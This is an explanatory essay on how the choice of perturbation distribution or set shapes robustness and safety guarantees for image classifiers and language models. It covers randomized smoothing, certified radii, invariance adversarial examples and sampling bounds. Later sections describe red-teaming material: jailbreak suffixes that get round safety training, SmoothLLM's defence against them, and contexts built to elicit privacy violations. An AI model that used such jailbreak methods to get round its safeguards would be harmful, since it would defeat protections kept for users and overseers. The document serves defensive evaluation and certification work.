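# The perturbation distribution as a hidden assumption in AI safety guarantees

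## What a perturbation test fixes in advance

In a perturbation test of an AI system, the tester changes something, runs the system again and records what happens. The change may be noise on a photograph, a swapped word in a prompt, an edit to text the system wrote, or new values for some of the numbers inside the network. Researchers use such tests to back claims that a classifier is robust, that an explanation of a decision reflects how the system made it, or that a particular part of a network carries out a particular task.

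Almost no test can try every possible change, so someone has to decide which changed versions to try and how often to try each one. That decision is the test's perturbation distribution. Some guarantees cover every change of a given kind, without assigning probabilities, and the changes they cover form a perturbation set. In both cases the choice comes before the result, and a figure such as "97% robust" holds only for that choice. Research on image classifiers commonly uses Gaussian (bell-shaped) or uniform random noise, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, call these choices "merely illustrative". In principle the assessor should justify a distribution with evidence from the application, though Wang and colleagues think this is often infeasible.

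### The four parts of a test

A perturbation test needs starting inputs, such as a benchmark of photographs or a file of user prompts, drawn from a base distribution $D$. It also needs a rule for changing each input, which is either a perturbation distribution $r$ or a perturbation set $\Delta$. The tester then needs a measure of behaviour $\ell$, which can be binary (1 if the system fails, 0 if it does not) or a quantity, such as how far a score moved. Finally, the test needs an aggregation rule to combine the results of many changes into one number.

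*Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a similar breakdown for methods that explain a model by deleting parts of its input. It sorts them by how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they analyse and how they summarise the effects. Tests of whether explanations are stable have the same form. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), Subhash, Chen and colleagues compare two such measures. "Max-sensitivity" is the largest change in the explanation within a given distance of the input, while "average-sensitivity" is the expected change under a distribution that the tester picks. They describe the choice of suitable perturbations as a key decision. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, also warns that this choice can significantly affect both the scores and their interpretation.

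### Average, quantile and worst case

Let $x$ be a starting input and $x'$ a changed version of it. The average form is

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim r(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\ell(x, x')\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means "average over", and $x \sim D$ means that $x$ is drawn at random from $D$. The inner average is over changed versions of one input, and the outer average is over inputs. If the measure is yes/no, $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the failure rate.

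The quantile form allows a small share of changes to go wrong. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, introduced it as a middle way between the average and the worst case. For a yes/no measure it is

$$R_{\rho} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbf{1}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{x' \sim r(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\ell(x, x') = 1\big] > \rho\,\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{P}$ is a probability, $\rho$ is the tolerance, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. An input counts as a failure only if more than a fraction $\rho$ of its changed versions fail. For a numeric measure, the tester finds the smallest value that $\ell$ exceeds with probability at most $\rho$ for each input, then averages these values over the inputs.

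The worst-case form has no perturbation distribution in it:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\sup_{x' \in \Delta(x)} \ell(x, x')\Big].$$

Here $\sup$ is the largest value that $\ell$ reaches (or comes arbitrarily close to) over the set $\Delta(x)$ of allowed versions of $x$. One damaging change is enough to fail the input, however unlikely that change is in practice. The outer average remains, so a classifier's "worst-case" score is the average of these worst cases over whatever inputs the tester started from.

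These are the main rules but not the only ones. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods for robustness to random perturbations, includes methods that use conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also note that earlier papers call the perturbation distribution the "input model".

### A ten-word example

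Suppose a filter reads ten-word prompts and blocks dangerous ones. It fails whenever words 3 and 7 both differ from the original prompt, whatever the new words are, and works in every other case. This weakness is the same for every prompt, so the base distribution doesn't matter for now.

| Changes the test tries | Aggregation rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One word, picked at random | Average | 0 |
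| Two different words, picked at random | Average | 1/45, about 2.2% |
| Each word independently, with probability 0.1 | Average | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |
| Each word independently, with probability 0.5 | Average | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% |
| Each word independently, with probability 0.1 | Quantile, 5% tolerance | 0 (every prompt passes) |
| Each word independently, with probability 0.5 | Quantile, 5% tolerance | 1 (every prompt fails) |
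| Any one word | Worst case | 0 |
| Any two words | Worst case | 1 (certain failure) |

All eight rows test the same filter, yet a tester could correctly report a perfect score or a total failure, depending on the row. Matching the tests on the average number of words they change doesn't help much. Replacing one random word and replacing each word independently with probability 0.1 both change one word per prompt on average, but only the second can change both word 3 and word 7 in the same prompt.

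The example also leaves out some choices that a real test would have to make. If only half of the possible substitute words at each position trigger the weakness, the 1% becomes 0.25%, so the result depends on where the new words come from as well as how many there are. The averages also depend on the base distribution. If only one prompt in five had the weakness, every average in the table would be one fifth as large.

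Real networks show the same spread. Wang and colleagues tested ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They let each colour value of each pixel change by at most 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Among images that the network had initially classified correctly, the label stayed the same 97.2% of the time under uniform noise and 95.3% under Gaussian noise. That rate fell to 76.3% when they trained a perturbation distribution to cause as many errors as possible within the same limit, and to 0% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of programs that search for the worst change.

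The choice of distribution can also reverse a comparison between models. ResNet50, a larger network than ResNet18, scored 94.9% under uniform noise, a little below ResNet18. Under the damaging distributions it scored 86.8%, about ten points above ResNet18. Wang and colleagues fitted those distributions to each network separately, so the second comparison does not test both networks under the same noise, but a buyer looking for the more robust network would still choose differently depending on which set of scores they used.

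Testing the worst case doesn't require choosing a distribution, but it does require choosing a set of allowed changes, and the table shows how much the result depends on whether that set allows one replacement or two. Wang and colleagues also prove that the worst-case score equals the score under the most damaging distribution, provided that any distribution is allowed, including one that puts all its weight on a single change. The worst case therefore amounts to one rather extreme perturbation distribution, and whether it is the relevant one depends on whether anybody is looking for that change.

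### Activations, sampling and written reasoning

Many of the systems under test are language models, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises that list step by step. The list at a given layer and token position is called an activation. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts techniques for inspecting networks to non-expert users, describes the sequence of activations at one position, known as the residual stream, as the model's running state for that token. Testers can overwrite an activation during a run and watch the output, so they can perturb activations as well as inputs.

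After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. Because of this process, called sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn.

Randomness therefore affects the result even when nobody perturbs the prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled answer shows a given behaviour. They found that many queries have a small but nonzero elicitation probability, including attempts to extract harmful instructions that the model nearly always refuses.

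The aggregation rule also matters. Suppose 1,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.1%. The largest of these probabilities, which Jones and colleagues call the worst-query risk, is 0.1%. The share of queries above a threshold such as 1% is zero. But if the model answers each query once, the probability of at least one bad answer is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

Some models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes models that use it to generate and compare several candidate answers before choosing one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that developers explicitly train these models to reason at length in this way, but that the chain of thought only partly represents the reasoning behind a prediction. The model samples the chain of thought in the same token-by-token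 way, and each new token depends on the text so far. A tester can therefore edit a sentence of the reasoning, or have the model generate it again, and see whether the answer changes.

### What a sample can guarantee

Testers usually cannot compute a failure rate exactly, so they draw a sample. Suppose that $n$ independent draws produce $k$ failures, and let $q$ be the unknown true failure rate. The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, gives a lower limit $\underline{q}$ and an upper limit $\overline{q}$ by solving

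$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, \underline{q}^{\,i} (1-\underline{q})^{n-i} = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, \overline{q}^{\,i} (1-\overline{q})^{n-i} = \frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

The sums are binomial probabilities, and $\binom{n}{i}$ counts the ways to place $i$ failures among $n$ draws. The upper limit is the failure rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer would have probability $\alpha/2$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions of the whole procedure. For example, ten failures in 1,000 draws give an interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%.

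Safety tests usually find no failures. If the true failure rate is $q$, the probability of $n$ draws without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of $q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. By this rule, 1,000 draws without a failure support a claim of "below 0.3%", and a claim of "below one in a million" requires about three million. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two-sided $\alpha/2$ in the zero-failure case, which makes the bound slightly looser, about $3.7/n$ at 95%.

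A system can pass every test and still have some risk of failure. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits the classic warning about this to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). In the ten-word example, a tester who replaces each word with probability 0.1 and stops after 100 draws has a 37% chance of seeing no failure. The textbook error bar, which relies on a normal approximation, doesn't help here because it shrinks to zero width when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). They consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide in practice and prefer other methods, but its extra width errs on the side of caution.

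All of this assumes independent draws. Bowyer and colleagues discuss reading tests that ask several questions about the same passage. Answers about one passage tend to be right or wrong together, so standard intervals that ignore the grouping are too narrow. The same can happen in perturbation tests. A hundred changed versions of each of ten prompts are not 1,000 independent draws from the base distribution, and a tester who puts $n = 1000$ into the formula will get a much tighter bound than the data support.

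A correct bound covers only the distribution that the tester sampled. If a tester runs the ten-word filter 1,000 times, replacing one random word each time, and sees no failures, the resulting bound of 0.3% is correct for one-word replacements. But when each word changes with probability 0.5, the failure rate is 25%, more than eighty times that bound. Running a million more one-word tests without a failure would push the bound towards zero without reducing the 25% failure rate.

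For language models, the sampled distribution includes settings that are easy to overlook, such as temperature. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's answers to one fixed prompt, they saw no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, state the conditions under which their certificates hold. A certificate is a proved or statistically bounded statement about behaviour over a stated set or distribution of inputs. Theirs cover models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. Each certificate requires that the other model's weights, sampling procedure and standing instructions, as well as the distribution of prompts, stay the same between certification and use. Any change that alters the certified distribution requires recomputing the certificate.

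*BEAVER* (2025) also specifies the source of its prompts. The adversarial contexts in its privacy test come from a bank of personas and instructions designed to get round safety training. For each of five models, the paper establishes with 95% confidence that at least 42% of these contexts are risky, though a different bank could give a different percentage.

Developers usually want to know about the deployment distribution, the inputs that the model will receive in real use. Extending a bound from the evaluation distribution to the deployment distribution requires a further assumption about how the two differ. Jones and colleagues assume that the two are equal. They add that data from a beta test can partly reduce the difference but cannot account for changes in use over time.

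## Certificates for image classifiers: norm balls and smoothing noise

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, to make a model get it wrong. In the standard illustration, adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda makes an image classifier label it a gibbon. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) also lists physical versions, such as patches that make a vehicle's software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

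Many defences looked strong until somebody ran a better attack, because a failed attack shows only that one search found no successful change. A certified defence instead provides a proof that no change in a stated perturbation set alters the label the classifier gives a particular image.

### Norm balls

In research on images the set is usually a norm ball, which contains every image within a fixed distance $r$ of the original. Write the change as a list of numbers $\delta$, one for each colour value of each pixel, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). The three common distances are

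$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, the $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. All three belong to the family of $\ell_p$ norms.

These norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet, has 150,528 colour values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Raising every value by 1/255 makes no visible difference. This change has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.004, an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.5 and an $\ell_1$ norm of 590. Switching a single colour value from 0 to 1 has a norm of 1 in all three. The uniform shift is therefore the larger change in $\ell_2$ but by far the smaller one in $\ell_\infty$.

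Researchers usually report certified accuracy at radius $r$, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof holds up to $r$.

### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved what became the standard certificate for large image networks. Their method takes any base classifier $f$ and builds a new classifier $g$ from it. To label an image, $g$ considers how $f$ would label noisy copies of that image and returns the most probable class:

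$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\mathbb{P}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big].$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, which the certifier adds independently to every colour value. The certifier estimates the probabilities from a sample:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the image, run $f$ on each, and take the most common class, A, as a guess.
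2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many of them $f$ labels A.
3. Turn the count into a lower confidence limit $p$ on the probability of A, using the one-sided Clopper-Pearson method at 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p$ is above one half, report class A and the radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise abstain.

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx 1.28$.

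The radius comes from a worst-case argument. Suppose an attacker adds $\delta$ to the image. The noisy copies now cluster around $x+\delta$ instead of $x$, and all the certifier knows about $f$ is that it returned A with probability at least $p$ around $x$. Among all the classifiers that fit this fact, the one that loses the most votes to the attack has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For that classifier, the probability of A falls to

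$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so A remains the majority class. The proof requires no assumptions about how $f$ works, so the method also applies to networks too large for other kinds of proof.

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is $0.5\times1.28\approx0.64$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. Roughly 90,300 votes out of 100,000 would support that value of $p$. Even a unanimous vote would give a radius of only about $3.8\sigma$, or 1.9, because the true failure rate could still be slightly above zero.

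More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes the images harder to recognise. With $\sigma=0.5$, the smoothed ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues classified 57% of test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 37% at $\ell_2$ radius 1. With $\sigma=1$, it classified 44% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 12% at radius 3. They certified 500 images, which took 110 seconds each.

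### The noise and the attacks

Smoothing involves both a perturbation distribution and a perturbation set, which are easy to confuse. The certifier draws noise from the distribution, while the attacker can pick any change in the set and need not use noise. In the example above, a typical noise pattern has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 194, roughly 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. The certificate covers every change with a norm up to 0.64, including one that an attacker designs with full knowledge of the network, but it does not cover individual images as noisy as the ones the certifier drew.

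In smoothing, the noise is part of the classifier, whereas an ordinary robustness test uses noise only to measure the network. A developer who certifies the smoothed classifier $g$ but deploys the network $f$ without the noisy vote has no certificate for the deployed system.

*UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022) describes in general terms how the choice of noise relates to the choice of norm. Any continuous noise distribution, together with the vote probabilities, determines a region of changes that cannot alter the label. The certified radius in a given norm is the radius of the largest ball in that norm that fits inside the region. One noise distribution therefore yields a radius in every norm, though the radii may differ greatly.

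For Gaussian noise the region is exactly an $\ell_2$ ball. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change outside it, some base classifier with the same vote probabilities would let the label flip. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, give the conversion to other norms. Since $p$ already stands for a probability here, let $m$ be the order of the norm and $d$ the number of colour values. For $m\ge2$, the Gaussian certificate guarantees

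$$R_m=\frac{\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{d^{\,1/2-1/m}}.$$

In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $1/m$ is zero, so the divisor is $\sqrt{d}$. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that is about 388, which reduces the radius of 0.64 to about 0.0017 per colour value. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039, so the certified $\ell_\infty$ ball is too small to contain any other image file. In $\ell_2$, however, the same certificate covers one-step changes to as many as 26,700 of the 150,528 values.

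The conversion is just as demanding for the limit of 16 brightness steps that Wang and colleagues used in their CIFAR-10 tests. An $\ell_2$ ball that contains every such change to a 32 by 32 colour image needs a radius of about 3.5. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, a Gaussian certificate reaches that radius only if $\sigma$ is above 0.9, a standard deviation comparable to the entire brightness range.

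Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat this mismatch as a security problem. An attacker who uses a different norm from the certifier may find a successful change that is small in the attacker's norm but outside the certified ball. They add that standard norm balls are unlikely to cover image rotations and shifts.

### Noise shapes and image size

If the noise determines the region, a certifier can try to choose noise that suits the attacks of interest. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, worked out which noise shape is best for each norm. Suppose the noise is uniform over a solid shape centred on the image. An attack shifts the shape, and the votes can change only by as much as the shifted shape sticks out of the original. Among shapes of equal volume, the best one sticks out least under the most damaging allowed shift.

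The answer is a Wulff crystal, the shape a crystal takes to minimise its surface energy, which physicists have studied since 1901. Against $\ell_2$ attacks it is a round ball, which fits the success of Gaussian noise. Against $\ell_1$ attacks it is a cube, so uniform noise is added to each colour value independently. Against $\ell_\infty$ attacks it is a polytope so complicated in high dimensions that it is hard to sample from, but a round ball is a reasonable substitute.

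Uniform noise over a cube unexpectedly gave better certificates against $\ell_1$ attacks than the Laplace noise used in earlier work. Laplace noise has a sharp peak at zero and longer tails than a Gaussian. On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% with uniform noise and 40% with Laplace noise at $\ell_1$ radius 1, and 25% and 14% at radius 4. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2, the figures were 43% and 16%. These radii still cover only small sets of attacks, since a radius of 1 allows a total change equal to switching one colour value fully on. Every change in the $\ell_1$ ball of radius 1 also lies in the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1, so the 37% that Cohen and colleagues had certified with Gaussian noise already applied to it.

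The optimality theorem covers only inputs on which the correct class barely wins the vote. For independent noise of these three kinds, Yang and colleagues show that the $\ell_1$ radius is simply the value that the noise in one colour value stays below with probability $p$. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in each case, the formula gives these radii:

| Vote probability $p$ | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise |
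|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 0.999 | 0.86 | 1.55 | 2.20 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius at vote shares of 0.6 and 0.9 and the smallest at 0.999. Its advantage in the experiments is therefore an empirical result that applies to the networks and images tested, with the best noise level chosen for each shape and radius. The shape of the noise matters mainly because it affects how votes convert to a radius. When Kumar and colleagues held the standard deviation fixed on CIFAR-10, the shape had almost no effect on how often the base classifier classified noisy images correctly.

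Results also depend on how the base network was trained. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tabulates earlier CIFAR-10 results at $\ell_1$ radius 1. For base networks trained on noisy images, uniform noise gives 59.4% and Laplace noise 38.8%. For those trained only on clean images, uniform noise gives 10.4% and Laplace noise 12.3%, both close to the 10% expected from guessing.

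Studies disagree about whether Gaussian noise is best for $\ell_2$. Yang and colleagues tried other round distributions and found that none beat the Gaussian. Hong and colleagues tuned the noise automatically and concluded that the Gaussian is not optimal. However, they find each radius by searching numerically for the smallest change that reaches the edge of the safe region, and if the search misses that change, it overstates the radius. Their result is therefore weaker evidence than a proved radius would be.

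Yang and colleagues proved a limit on smoothing in $\ell_m$ norms with $m > 2$ that holds whatever the shape of the noise. If a method uses only the vote probability and keeps enough information to tell distant images apart, the largest radius it can certify shrinks at least as fast as $d^{-(1/2-1/m)}$. In $\ell_\infty$ this is $1/\sqrt{d}$, the same rate as in the worked example, so Gaussian noise is the best possible there up to a constant factor.

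Uniform noise, which did best against $\ell_1$ attacks, does much worse against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Kumar and colleagues showed that it cannot guarantee an $\ell_\infty$ radius above $2\sqrt{3}\,\sigma/d$ for all classifiers. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $d=150{,}528$ colour values, this limit is about 0.00001, more than 140 times smaller than the Gaussian radius of 0.0017.

The limit leaves some room for improvement. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise. A certifier can therefore raise $\sigma$ to recover part of the loss. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier method that collects information about the base classifier beyond its vote probability, but it needs about 100 times as much computation. They proved their own result only for two classes, and left open whether a method that makes better use of many classes could improve on it.

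### When the ball contains a different digit

A larger radius is a better guarantee only if every image in the ball should have the same label. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same answer for every image. No attack can change its output, so it is perfectly robust but useless. They call an input an invariance adversarial example if someone has changed what it shows but the model's answer stays the same.

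Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, used such examples against a certified model that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. The model's makers had proved it at least 87% accurate on the test set under any change with an $\ell_\infty$ norm up to 0.4. That ball is very large. It lets an attacker raise black from 0 to 0.4 and lower white from 1 to 0.6, and at 0.5 the attacker could turn every image into the same flat grey.

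One of the researchers edited 50 test digits by hand, within the 0.4 limit, until each seemed to show a different digit. The team then showed 40 people a mix of edited and unedited digits. For 88% of the hand-edited images, at least 70% of the people who labelled the image chose the same new digit. The certified model's labels matched the human labels on 12% of the 50 hand-edited images. On 100 images from an automated version of the attack, the model gave the original test label 96% of the time and matched the human labels 63% of the time.

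The proof behind the 87% correctly shows that the model keeps the original label throughout the ball, but in these cases the original label was no longer right. A person searched for these examples, so the 12% is not a failure rate for the ball as a whole. But the 87% was a claim about every change in the ball, so a deliberate search is a fair test of it.

Mangal and colleagues state the missing condition in a theorem. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true accuracy against any attacker within radius $r$ if images with different correct labels lie at least $2r$ apart and the correct label never changes within $r$ of a natural image. The hand-edited digits violate the second requirement.

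Tramèr and colleagues ran six networks on the automated examples at radius 0.4 that had changed people's labels. The undefended network matched the new human labels on 51% of them, while the five defended networks matched on between 8% and 27%. Training the defended networks to be insensitive to large changes had also made them insensitive to some meaningful ones.

The same problem exists in principle for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, a change of $\ell_2$ size 19, and showed that random noise of the same size is barely visible. A classifier that treats all changes of that size alike must misclassify one of the two images. Certified radii on ImageNet are much smaller than 19, so the problem has not yet affected certificates there.

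Tramèr and colleagues show that building a distance aligned with human judgement is as hard as building a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned if, for any image, every image with the same correct label is closer than every image with a different one. Given such a distance and one correctly labelled example of each class, we can classify any new image perfectly by giving it the label of its nearest example, which by definition has the correct label. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance by setting it to 0 for two images of the same class and 1 otherwise.

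Certificates can exist under a crude distance despite the lemma. Alignment requires any two pictures of cats to be closer together than any cat is to any dog, whereas a certificate needs only a ball small enough that the right label doesn't change inside it. But under a crude distance, a ball large enough to cover all the harmless changes also includes some harmful ones.

### Smaller radii, perceptual distances and unforeseen attacks

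Mangal and colleagues defend small norm balls as a minimal requirement. If people cannot see a change to an image, a classifier used for security should give the same output, whatever else it must withstand. They add that the same mathematics extends to some changes outside norm balls, such as rotations, where a certifier can bound the angle instead of the change in pixels.

Smaller radii avoid the false guarantee, but not all of its side effects. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks robust only to $\ell_\infty$ changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to their invariance examples than an undefended network. Those examples lay well outside the smaller ball, so they did not contradict any guarantee at 0.1, but they show that the training affects behaviour outside that ball. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped somewhat, although networks trained against large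 changes still did worse than the undefended one.

Choosing a safe radius is also hard. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied CIFAR-10 networks under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, where the best accuracy at the time barely exceeded 70%. They predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling. In a small study, they estimated that human accuracy on the attacked images also levels off near 90%, because some attacks produce images that no longer match their original labels. A perfect score on that benchmark would therefore suggest that a model is excessively invariant, since it would have to give those images their original labels anyway.

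Another reply replaces the norm with a perceptual distance, usually computed by a second neural network. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) cites a defence of this kind. Mangal and colleagues object that nobody can define "looks the same" in general precisely enough to certify it. A learned distance is a model with its own weaknesses, and an attacker could fool it and the classifier at once. The certificate would then misdescribe what it covers, which is worse than certifying a crude but exact ball.

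A third approach offers no proof and instead tests a model on kinds of attack that were absent from its training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built ImageNet-UA, which included four new attacks. They found that the defences of the time gave little robustness to unforeseen attacks, so success inside one norm ball did not carry over to other changes. But the designers of the benchmark had to choose the attacks, and developers can train against a suite once it is public.

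### Certified robustness in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has reduced the computation certificates require and extended them to larger networks. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise passes through an approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026), which also aims to reduce computation, still started from the 2019 Gaussian certificate.

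The main alternative uses a network's Lipschitz constant instead of noise. A network has Lipschitz constant $K$ if its output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in its input. With two classes, if the network's score is positive for one class and negative for the other, flipping the label requires changing the input by at least the size of the score divided by $K$. This guarantee is deterministic, so it has no 0.1% chance of error from sampling. Simple estimates of $K$ for a deep network are far too high, so researchers build networks from layers that keep $K$ at 1.

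*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks to two billion parameters. On ImageNet at $\ell_2$ radius 1, certified accuracy rose to 22.4%, from 14.2% for the earlier Lipschitz network it was compared with. A second version, trained for the smaller radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), reached 41.2%. On CIFAR-10, with extra synthetic training images, the largest network classified 92.7% of clean images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 81.7% at radius 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

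The deterministic guarantee still comes with lower certified accuracy than smoothing. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify 37% of images at radius 1 and 49% at radius 0.5, although they tested only 500 images and each certificate had a small chance of error. Both methods leave most ImageNet photographs without a certificate at radius 1, a distance too small for an attacker to raise every colour value by even one step.

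Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates are not yet ready to secure deployed systems, partly because inputs in real use don't come with correct labels, as test inputs do. A certificate for a live input shows only how far that input is from one with a different prediction. The prediction may already be wrong, and the input may already be an adversarial example, since those can receive certificates too. Mangal and colleagues state that if a live input passes the check at radius $r$, and any attacker changed the original by no more than $r$ in the same norm, then the model gives the answer it would have given without the attack. Cullen and colleagues accept this but doubt that real attackers will keep their changes within that radius.

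## Certificates for language models: edits, prompts and prompt distributions

The $\ell_2$ norm has faults, but a radius of 1 means the same thing to everyone who uses it to certify image classifiers. Researchers have not agreed on a comparable distance for text. Replacing "public" with "private" in the request "List the public email addresses" changes only one word but makes the request harmful. "Which of these contacts can anyone look up?" shares almost no words with the original request but means much the same.

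Even the number of changes to a prompt depends on how they are counted. If someone types an extra space at the start of a 200-character prompt, edit distance counts one insertion. Hamming distance compares the two texts position by position and can count nearly 200 changes, because every character shifts by one place. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that an extra space can also change how software splits the prompt into tokens, the units a language model reads.

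Certificates for language models therefore differ in what they allow to vary. A certificate may cover every edit up to some limit, prompts drawn from a specified distribution, or only the randomness in the answers to one prompt. A claim such as "this assistant does not reveal private email addresses" leaves this open, so the developer has to decide which of these to certify.

### Random character changes and bounded edits

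A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. Some automated jailbreaks add a string of characters, called a suffix, to a harmful request. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, relies on such strings being fragile. It adapts the noisy vote used for images:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and replace a fixed share of the characters in each, either at scattered positions or in one consecutive block.
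2. Run the model on every copy and check each response for harmful content.
3. Take a majority vote and return a response that agrees with it.

The original guarantee assumes that the suffix $S$ is "$k$-unstable", meaning that changing $k$ or more of its characters always disables it:

$$d_H(S,S')\ge k\;\Longrightarrow\;\mathrm{JB}(S')=0.$$

Here $d_H$ is Hamming distance, and $\mathrm{JB}(S')$ is 1 if the request followed by $S'$ produces a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, the assumption also rules out any second working suffix that differs from the first in $k$ or more places. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama2 and Vicuna, two open models with seven billion parameters each. The attacks' success rate fell gradually as more characters changed and did not drop to zero.

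They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, "$(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable", which lets a small share of the changed copies still succeed:

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\mathrm{JB}(S')=1 \;\big|\; d_H(S,S')\ge k\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

The probability is over the defence's own random changes. Let $X$ be the number of changes that land in the suffix. Each copy defeats the attack with probability $\alpha\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{P}[X\ge k]$, and the chance that at least half of the $N$ copies do so follows from the binomial formula.

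In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24 at scattered positions. Their fitted curve for the attack's success rate on Llama2 is $0.292e^{-0.376k}+0.013$, which falls below 5% when six suffix characters are changed ($k=6$). The probability that at least six of the 24 changes land in the suffix is 97.8%, so $\alpha$ is at least $0.95\times0.978$, or about 93%. They suggest ten copies for a target of 95%, but by their formula three copies already give 98.6%, and ten give more than 99.99%.

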